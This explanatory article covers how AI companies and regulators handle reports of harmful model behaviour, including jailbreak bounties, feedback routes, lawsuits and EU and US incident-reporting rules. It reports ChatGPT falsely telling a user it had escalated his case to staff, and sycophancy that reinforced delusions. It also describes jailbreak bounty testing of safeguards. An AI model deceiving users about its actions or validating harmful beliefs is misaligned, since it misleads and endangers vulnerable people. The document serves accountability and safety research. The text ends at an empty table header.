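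Anthropic already had an invitation-only program that paid for reports of safety issues in its released models. The 2024 round, announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, was narrower. Participants got access to unreleased safeguards. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions.

Anthropic later published details of that testing. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. A jailbreak succeeded only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden queries in detail. Over two months, some 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. In a later summary, Anthropic reported that the first generation of classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks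 from 86% to 4.4% and had come close to preventing universal ones. The remaining gap matters because a single universal jailbreak could be enough to defeat the safeguards, but Anthropic still published far more than companies usually do about what a bounty has tested.

The next round was part of Anthropic's preparations for the stricter protections that its own policy requires for more capable models. It ran until May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The company also began accepting reports from people who had merely come across a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or a public forum.

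OpenAI's bounties concentrate on biology. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got all ten questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answered could win $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened a month earlier, had nearly the same terms but did not explicitly require researchers to avoid triggering moderation.

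With a fixed set of questions, OpenAI also doesn't have to decide whether a prompt framed as a stage play and one framed as a film script exploit the same flaw, since it can pay the first person whose prompt works on every question. But a prompt that reliably extracts dangerous answers to four questions and fails on the others may earn little or nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shortened the test to five questions and offers no separate prize for using several prompts. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward. The company didn't explain the increase, which might mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find or that OpenAI worries more about them. It also didn't say whether anyone had won an earlier round.

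To take part, researchers must apply with their name, affiliation and experience, then sign a nondisclosure agreement. In the earlier rounds, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, and all communication with the company. OpenAI also invites people from a list of trusted specialists in testing models for biological risks. Limiting access makes sense because the program encourages people to seek dangerous information. But a researcher who already has a worrying jailbreak can't just submit it for a reward, and must be accepted before taking the test.

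### Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's newest program followed a dispute about how serious one jailbreak was. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

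When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic hasn't mentioned a reward, so the program may only review submissions. Unlike the earlier rounds, it doesn't require the jailbreak to be universal.

Anthropic has since published an early draft of its severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores four things and adds them up:

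- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic can raise, for instance if no fix is available soon.

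Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The score for how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak also depends on what its discoverer does with it. A jailbreak scores zero on that measure if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public.

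A scale like this should help Anthropic explain to a government why one jailbreak is an emergency and another isn't.

### The unpaid mailbox

For other concerns about model behavior, Anthropic's security policy gives an email address that begins with "modelbugbounty", though the policy mentions no payment. Anthropic asks only for enough detail to replicate the issue. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that works every time, but a user with one troubling conversation may not be able to provide it.

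Reporters may also have trouble finding the address. Anthropic's security.txt file, where a security researcher would probably look first, lists only the HackerOne form as a contact. In 2024, Anthropic was telling people with the same kinds of reports to write to a different mailbox.

Anthropic has not published a response time for the mailbox. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and it made the same promise in a separate disclosure program that it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026). That program also excluded adversarial testing of models and the content of their answers, and sent jailbreak reports to the same mailbox.

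In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a record posted on GitHub, a researcher with the username AIM-Nelson (2026) describes reporting an alleged universal jailbreak to Anthropic on February 17 and going public after 94 days. According to this account, the researcher received no reply from the mailbox in that time, not even an automatic one.

Anthropic did reply elsewhere, although the account's title refers to "94 Days of Non-Response". On February 27, a member of its Safeguards team sent two template messages sixteen minutes apart, describing the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" in the first and forwarding it to an unnamed security team in the second. AIM-Nelson also submitted two reports through HackerOne, which were dismissed, and wrote to Anthropic again in April after it released a new model. The record contains no further substantive reply.

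This is one person's account. AIM-Nelson lets only Anthropic and regulators verify the jailbreak, so other readers can't tell whether the company neglected a serious finding. The correspondence does suggest a routing problem. Someone at Anthropic treated the report first as feedback and then as a security matter, although the company's security programs excluded jailbreaks.

Anthropic responded in more detail to a claim that another researcher made publicly in June 2026. According to Kovacs of SecurityWeek, the company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. Fable 5 was new and politically sensitive, so this response may not be typical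 of how Anthropic treats ordinary reports. Still, if researchers believe that a public post gets a faster answer than a private email, fewer will report privately first.

Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock. It did not say whether the mailbox was one of them.

### What the rewards favor

OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, nearly seven times the public safety bounty's maximum for a hijacked agent. It will probably pay nothing for evidence that a chatbot routinely gives harmful advice. These maximums don't show what OpenAI has paid, but researchers can use them to judge which problems are worth their time.

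Companies have good reasons to pay more for reports about rare, catastrophic misuse. Few people have the skills to find a universal jailbreak, and one that reached a capable attacker could contribute to many deaths. The companies also need to know whether particular defenses work. Anthropic lists its bounty among its safeguards against misuse, along with manually vetting some users and using contractors to watch forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. A bounty used this way is a test that the company designs and schedules, rather than a way to collect whatever outsiders happen to notice.

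Everyday harm can nonetheless add up. Suppose a chatbot endorses stopping prescribed medicine in one out of every 1,000 conversations about the subject. A million such conversations would include about 1,000 endorsements. A researcher who tested thousands of realistic conversations could estimate the rate and identify the wordings that raise it. A bounty could reward this skilled work, but OpenAI's public program has no category for it.

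A company could adapt the bio bounties by publishing a fixed set of medical situations and paying researchers who show that ordinary questions produce dangerous advice above a certain rate. Deciding which questions are ordinary would be hard. Jailbreakers are supposed to write strange prompts, because real attackers would. Researchers studying sycophancy would also have a financial incentive to write strange prompts, but their results would then reveal little about what happens to normal users. Someone at the company would have to judge whether each conversation was realistic, which would be slower and easier to dispute than checking ten answers. Such a bounty may still be possible, but it would probably work better as a commissioned study than as an open competition.

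OpenAI tracks unexpected model behavior and publishes reports of it. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that the company itself had observed over the previous six months. OpenAI has no bounty designed for such behavior, so an outsider who notices something similar in ChatGPT will most likely have to use a feedback button or write to customer support.

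## Feedback buttons, customer support and trust and safety teams

Most people who see a chatbot do something harmful are ordinary users who have never heard of a safety bounty. If ChatGPT encourages one of them to stop taking a prescribed medicine, they can press the thumbs-down button under the answer, report some kinds of content from a menu, write to customer support or fill in a web form for reporting abuse. None of these takes technical skill, but each sends OpenAI different information, and users have little way of knowing which will reach someone who can help.

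### What each route sends

According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user can press thumbs-down, pick "Safety or Legal concern" from a list of issues, and follow the prompts to submit feedback. The instructions end at that point and don't mention a reply.

The feedback button sends more than the one bad answer. People who have opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their chats can still give feedback, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that feedback includes the entire conversation. Software developers have a similar button in the Playground, a site for trying out OpenAI's models. If the owner of the organization's account has switched on sharing, that button can send OpenAI every message up to that point and any uploaded files. According to the feedback form, the company may use the chat to improve and train its models. In July 2025, Anthropic's help pages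 likewise treated feedback on Claude as explicit permission to train on the conversation.

Whoever investigates a report needs to see the whole conversation. An answer that praises someone for "listening to your body" looks harmless unless the investigator knows that the user had earlier mentioned giving up epilepsy drugs. But the same conversation may contain the user's psychiatric history, and some people will not report the answer if that history could become training data. A company could avoid this problem by letting users submit a conversation for investigation only.

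A thumbs-down is also hard to interpret as training data, since it can mean that an answer was dangerous, wrong or just unwelcome. A thumbs-up can be worse, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in *Amended OpenAI Complaint* (Brooks, 2025), the company later acknowledged that this had weakened the main training signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A user who is pleased to hear that they can stop their medicine may well press thumbs-up, so a count of negative ratings will probably miss many of the worst cases of sycophancy.

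People can also use the menus inside ChatGPT to report other material, including advertisements, shared links (web pages that show a copy of someone's conversation) and GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build). OpenAI lets people report either a conversation with a GPT or the whole GPT. This helps distinguish a single bad answer, which may be the model's fault, from a problem caused by the builder, such as a GPT designed to give bad medical advice.

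OpenAI's *Report Content* form takes reports of possible policy violations and illegal content. It asks for direct links to the material and whether the reporter believes it is illegal. Copyright and trademark complaints have separate forms, and statutory takedown notices follow their own legal rules. A form that relies on links works well for reporting a shared page or a GPT, but less well for someone who has received a threatening document by email, because the private chat that produced the document has no public link.

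The table compares the four routes. The last column is partly inferred, because OpenAI says much more about how to submit reports than about what it does with them.

| Route | What OpenAI receives | Known readers | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | The conversation and the user's choice of issue | Not public | Training data, or evidence of a problem with the model |
| In-app report | A shared page, GPT or ad, usually with a reason | The Model Quality team, for some content | Filters, or action against the content |
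| Email to support | Whatever the user writes and attaches | Support agents | An individual reply |
| Abuse form | Links, an explanation and whether the content seems illegal | The Model Quality team, for some content | Enforcement of usage rules |

OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review "reported domains and other content" and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources. This team could presumably deal with a quack medical website that ChatGPT keeps citing. The company doesn't say whether the team also reviews reports of sycophancy, or when a report from any of the four routes counts as an incident.

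### Reports about the model and reports about another person

A user who reports bad medical advice from a model and a victim who reports that someone is using the model against them need different things from the company. The user has the whole conversation and needs the company to change the model. The victim usually has only what the other person sent, such as a fake document or an abusive letter, not the chat that produced it. The company can look up that chat, decide whether the sender broke its rules, and warn or ban them.

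Social networks and online marketplaces created trust and safety teams to judge whether one user was abusing another, and the teams' main tools still act on accounts and content. Those tools are less useful against a sycophantic chatbot, because the only person in the conversation is the one who complained, and banning that person wouldn't fix the chatbot. Such a report needs to reach people who can change the model, but a support agent who mostly deals with passwords and refunds may not know who those people are.

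Some reports fit neither description. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his prescribed medication. She said he was having a delusional breakdown and that the chatbot had also called his parents dangerous. The conversation was her son's, and he wasn't using ChatGPT to attack her. She may not have been able to open the chat to use the thumbs-down button, and she may not have had the link requested on the abuse form.

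### Allan Brooks and the false escalation

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks eventually stopped believing this with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

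Brooks then tried to report what had happened by telling ChatGPT. The chatbot falsely said it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked for proof, it made up a convincing procedure in which automatic and manual flags had gone to the trust and safety team, and staff would review the chat as a "high-severity incident".

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the full conversation and published an analysis in October 2025. He knew that ChatGPT had not been able to contact staff in this way, but found its claims so persuasive that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained the ability. The company confirmed that it had not.

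This is a serious failure for an intake route, because someone who believes they have already made a report has little reason to make another. It is also one of the easier failures to test for, since a company can ask its chatbot thousands of times to report a conversation and count how often it claims to have done so. The chatbot could instead point users to the thumbs-down button, which does send the conversation. According to Futurism, one of Adler's main recommendations is that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do.

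Brooks alleges in his lawsuit that he also emailed OpenAI support to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered full transcripts, and had to write several times before a person answered. According to the complaint, the agent who replied wrote that the experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

Nolan reports that Adler was less impressed, finding most of OpenAI's replies generic or misdirected. By his account, support offered advice on personalization settings and did not escalate the case to the trust and safety team, although Brooks had described the psychological harm and sent excerpts of the conversation. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can recognize that a report is serious and still have no procedure for passing it on. However, Adler was judging from outside the company, and someone there may have forwarded the case without telling Brooks.

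Trust and safety may also not have been the right team for Brooks's report. It might have responded fastest to a person in distress, but the problem was the model's behavior, not someone using ChatGPT to abuse him, so the people who train the model also needed to see the conversation.

OpenAI already had tools that could have helped its staff find Brooks's case. Adler ran the company's classifiers, automated systems that label text, on more than 200 messages ChatGPT sent Brooks in one conversation. They flagged 83% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. The complaint doesn't give rates for ordinary conversations, so it's hard to tell how unusual these figures are. Still, they suggest that OpenAI could have searched for similar cases without waiting for a user to complain. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected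 from the rest of the safety loop".

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, strengthened safeguards on sensitive topics, and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, logged the case in August 2025 as *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man*. The entry includes an AI-written summary and isn't an official OECD judgment.

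Brooks sued in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called his case and others filed with it "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law, which publishes his legal filings. OpenAI has confirmed that ChatGPT couldn't escalate the conversation, but Brooks's claims about the company's negligence and the cause of his illness remain allegations.

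### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Other users took their complaints to the FTC. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency received over about a year and released in response to a public records request. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Others described physical harm, including a dog that fell ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice and a person who suffered skin burns after following its instructions for cleaning a washing machine. The FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) also includes an allegation that OpenAI had exposed private conversations through public shared links.

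The FTC removed identifying details before releasing the complaints, so Gizmodo could not verify them. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of what ChatGPT did to any particular person, but better evidence of what people expected when they tried to report a problem.

The mother in Utah said she had not tried to resolve the matter with OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. OpenAI offered other ways to contact it, but a parent dealing with a psychiatric emergency could easily miss a menu under a chatbot's answer or not realize that it was meant for reporting this kind of problem.

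A user in Pennsylvania described a similar false escalation that happened several weeks before Brooks's. In early April 2025, the user spent hours writing about an illness and past trauma, and asked ChatGPT to save the work. The chatbot allegedly replied that it had alerted human support and was contacting them every hour. The user said they waited for help while their blood pressure rose to dangerous levels, and then learned that ChatGPT had contacted nobody. If this account is accurate, OpenAI could have learned about the problem before Brooks ran into it.

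A complainant in Virginia said ChatGPT had convinced them that assassins were hunting them. They asked for a human representative, compensation and a written acknowledgment of harm. They also wanted the complaint sent to OpenAI's trust and safety leadership and treated "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report". The complainant evidently knew that how a company categorizes a complaint would affect its response. A researcher had the same problem with Anthropic in 2026, when its staff first described an alleged universal jailbreak as feedback.

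### A stalking victim's warning

On April 9, 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *Complaint* (Doe, 2026) alleges that her former boyfriend became convinced through ChatGPT that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. It alleges that when she urged him to seek help, he used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her, one of which gave her an "integrity" score of 26%, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

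OpenAI had dealt with this user before the woman contacted it. On August 28, 2025, it deactivated his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, saying it would not consider any more requests. The next day it told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access.

The man then emailed OpenAI because his paid subscription had not come back. He included a link to one of the reports about Doe, which he called "AI scientific research". OpenAI's answer dealt only with the subscription, advising him to check that he had logged in to the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. The linked report would have given any reader a reason for concern, but the complaint does not establish that anyone opened it.

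On November 13, Doe reported him in an email to OpenAI's trust and safety address and two support addresses, copying the FBI and the San Francisco police. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026) reproduces the email. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, and said ChatGPT was letting him produce harassing material on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve seven months of his data.

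This was a good abuse report by most standards, because it identified the person, the method and the harm, and asked for specific action. Doe also reported a problem with the model. She believed that the chatbot's official-looking documents were reinforcing the man's delusions. A ban might have stopped him, at least on that account, but ChatGPT could still have written similar documents for somebody else. OpenAI would have needed both its trust and safety team and the people responsible for the model's behavior to deal with everything in her email.

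Her email did not mention the August deactivation, so someone at OpenAI would have had to look up the account to connect the two. It also left out a screenshot the man had sent her in September, which showed a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe says she had not noticed the title at the time. A victim often can't supply the most alarming evidence, so it matters whether anyone checks the account.

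OpenAI Support replied the next day. The agent called the report "extremely serious and troubling", said the company was carefully reviewing it, and invited Doe to send more documents. The agent also wrote that, for privacy reasons, OpenAI could not discuss enforcement against particular users. The complaint describes this email as a promise to take "appropriate action", but OpenAI said only that it takes such action where it identifies violations.

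Doe says that she heard nothing more and that the man kept his access. He allegedly left her threatening voicemails over the following weeks and, on December 31, sent her family an encoded message suggesting that she had disappeared and might be dead. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

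Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it first learned of the matter on April 8 and suspended the man's account that day. This is hard to reconcile with the email that OpenAI Support sent in November. The company may have meant that April 8 was when it first heard about the arrest or the man's expected release, or when its lawyers first heard about the case. If the lawyers learned of it only in April, the company had the November report for almost five months before they heard about the case.

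The complaint also stresses that the November reply came from the support address and not from the trust and safety team. But an outsider can't tell from the address which team handled a report. In August, the man received a message from the trust and safety address that an agent had signed "OpenAI Support". The same people may answer both mailboxes, or one team may reply while another investigates.

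Some of the other evidence against OpenAI is also uncertain. Doe has not seen the man's chats and relies mostly on material he sent her. Her lawyers cite a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent intent, but *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, says the title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen. That seems right, since a list of his files includes a paper on that theory. The weapons label may also have been a false alarm, as OpenAI's reversal implied. Even so, clearing him of weapons activity in August would not have addressed a harassment complaint in November.

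In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO*, Doe (2026) asked the court to order OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, and notify other potential victims named in his chats. On April 13, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs. The temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI had mishandled her report.

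OpenAI argued that a court order barring a man from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy shares some of that concern, particularly because the man wasn't there to defend himself, but notes that OpenAI could choose to cut him off without raising the same problem. A company's own abuse-reporting route is therefore especially valuable to a victim, because staff can enforce the company's rules within hours, while a court has to consider the rights of someone who may be absent.

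Privacy is a reasonable ground for not telling one person what happened to another's account, but without that information Doe could not tell whether anyone had acted on her warning. OpenAI could have given her a case number and told her when a reviewer had finished, without revealing the decision. She would then have known whether to keep pressing the company or rely on the police.

### Handling reports at this scale

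The number of people who might need help makes all of this harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages meant roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If one in 100 people in the first group wrote to support, agents would receive 5,600 messages a week, mixed in with requests about passwords and payments. Generic replies are unsurprising under these conditions, but they are still dangerous.

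The scale is also this route's main strength. Bounty reports come from people who go looking for flaws, whereas anyone who comes across a flaw can use a feedback button, in any language and in conversations that a tester would never think to try. Because the conversation comes with the report, staff can see how the model behaved over hundreds of messages. They may then find patterns by analysing feedback in bulk, which is why Google prefers this route for content problems. This work doesn't require a fast answer to each person, so the button is much better suited to finding recurring faults than to handling emergencies.

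Adler's recommendations address both uses. He wants companies to use their safety classifiers properly, nudge people to start fresh chats before a long one goes wrong, and staff their support teams adequately. OpenAI has described progress mainly on the chatbot itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when Doe sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and guides people toward real-world support. The chatbot changes could prevent some future cases like Brooks's. OpenAI did not mention more support staff, or any change in how agents pass on a report like Doe's, in that statement or the one about Brooks.

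## Legal departments and mandatory incident reports

Some reports end up with a company's lawyers, no matter who receives them first. Like engineers, lawyers want to know what went wrong with the model, but they also want to know what the company must do, by what date, and how its reply would look in court. For some reports, the law sets a deadline that the company can't extend.

### How a report becomes a legal matter

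If the owner of the website that lost half its pages writes to the AI agent's developer for help, that is an ordinary complaint. A letter from the owner's lawyer asking for $50,000 and threatening to sue is a demand letter, which support staff will probably forward to the legal department. A statutory notice is a request in a form that a law prescribes, such as a request to remove an intimate image. A subpoena is a binding demand for documents or testimony. Regulators can also ask questions informally, and the company then has to decide how much to volunteer.

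A complaint that makes no legal demand can still become evidence that the company knew about a danger. Doe's email to OpenAI in November 2025 looked like an abuse report, but by April it was central to a lawsuit. The people who read the support mailbox therefore have to recognize legal risk in ordinary complaints, where it is easiest to overlook.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, US courts require it to keep the relevant records, including those it would normally delete. An AI company might need to keep the conversation, the account's history, any automated safety flags and its employees' messages about the report. It may also need to keep the version of the model involved, because testing a newer one won't show how the old one behaved.

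Lawyers can keep part of an investigation confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects private communications made to get or give legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether a company is liable for a sycophantic chatbot would probably be privileged, and the chat logs would not. An engineer's analysis of why the chatbot was sycophantic might be privileged, depending largely on why the engineer wrote it. Lawyers therefore have a reason to direct the investigation and limit who sees the results.

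Legal departments also have a reason to limit what support agents write. The agent who conceded to Allan Brooks that safeguards had failed gave his lawyers a useful sentence for his complaint. A company lawyer reviewing the reply would probably have cut that admission. Legal caution may be one reason people who report serious harm get bland answers.

Internal records can also end up with a regulator. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency wants documents on safety incidents, among other things, as Curi first reported in *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the subpoenas cover reports from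 users and researchers, but anyone at either company who now writes up an incident has to consider that the FTC may read it.

### Notices about illegal content

Since February 2024, Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting services to let anyone report specific content they consider illegal. To submit a complete notice, the sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, declare that the notice is made in good faith and normally identify themselves. OpenAI's Report Content form follows much the same pattern.

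The company must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and objective way, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The act doesn't set a deadline in days, but companies have a strong incentive to act quickly. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. A notice can establish that knowledge if a diligent company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal analysis. If the company then leaves the content up, it may lose its protection.

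Article 16 applies less clearly to chatbots. Hosting means storing information that a user supplied and asked the service to store. A public page showing a shared ChatGPT conversation and a custom GPT both fit that description fairly well. A private answer fits badly, because the model wrote it and it has no public address to report. The user whose chatbot encouraged them to stop taking medicine probably can't use this procedure, and bad advice is often legal anyway. The procedure is more likely to cover a chatbot that posts publicly on a social network.

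The US Take It Down Act is much narrower. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent. The FTC enforces these rules.

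Covered platforms are mainly public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' content. An image generator that returns pictures privately is probably not covered, though a public gallery attached to it might be. In either case, removing one picture doesn't stop the generator from making another.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not supply an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. These must prevent such output and "correct observed or reported misuse". If a company ignores repeated reports that its tool can digitally undress real people in photos, those reports could help show that the product is illegal. The people who build the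 safeguards therefore need to hear about the complaints that the trust and safety team receives.

### Serious incidents under EU law

Companies must also report some incidents to the authorities. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

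Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

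The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An AI developer could help preserve evidence for that evaluation by keeping a copy of the model before retraining it. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns.

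The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify and govern them. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect yet.

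Reports under Article 73 normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the same company developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report usually goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office can also order such a company to retain data and documents.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can choose to comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which OpenAI has signed. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

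The code's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms, which include serious harm to mental health. It needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model led to the harm. If the code had applied when Brooks wrote to OpenAI, the company might have had to decide whether weeks of delusion counted as serious harm to his mental health.

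The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can follow later and must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

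The code also requires companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That qualifier weakens the requirement considerably, because the code doesn't clearly require a company without a reporting channel to create one. It also doesn't specify which team should read the reports or guarantee a reply to the people who send them.

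Many reports of harmful behavior would not count as serious incidents. If a user ignores a chatbot's advice to stop taking medicine, the company doesn't have to report it. If the user follows the advice and becomes seriously ill, the 15-day limit probably applies. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions isn't a serious incident unless somebody uses them to cause harm, although a company reporting an incident would have to mention any related near misses. Other events are hard to classify. Constantin (2026) makes this point about OpenAI agents that filled a dormant wiki with posts, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

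### California and New York

Two US states have incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
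- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer must report most incidents within 15 days and notify law enforcement of an imminent threat within 24 hours. The enacted law counts both periods from when the developer discovers the incident. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public, so an outsider who gets no answer from a company can go directly to the state.

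That person may never learn what happened next. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may be able to have trade secrets removed first, according to the news organization CalMatters (2025). The office will start reporting on the incidents in 2027. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences the companies' reports will have.

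New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will accept reports from developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general will enforce the law. IRMI, which publishes research on insurance and risk, notes that private individuals can't sue under it.

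The start of the 72-hour period matters as much as its length. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor said the period begins when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. The memo preceded the final text, so this starting point is provisional in the table. The answers in the last column are partly inferences from each law's wording.

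| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can an outsider's report start the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
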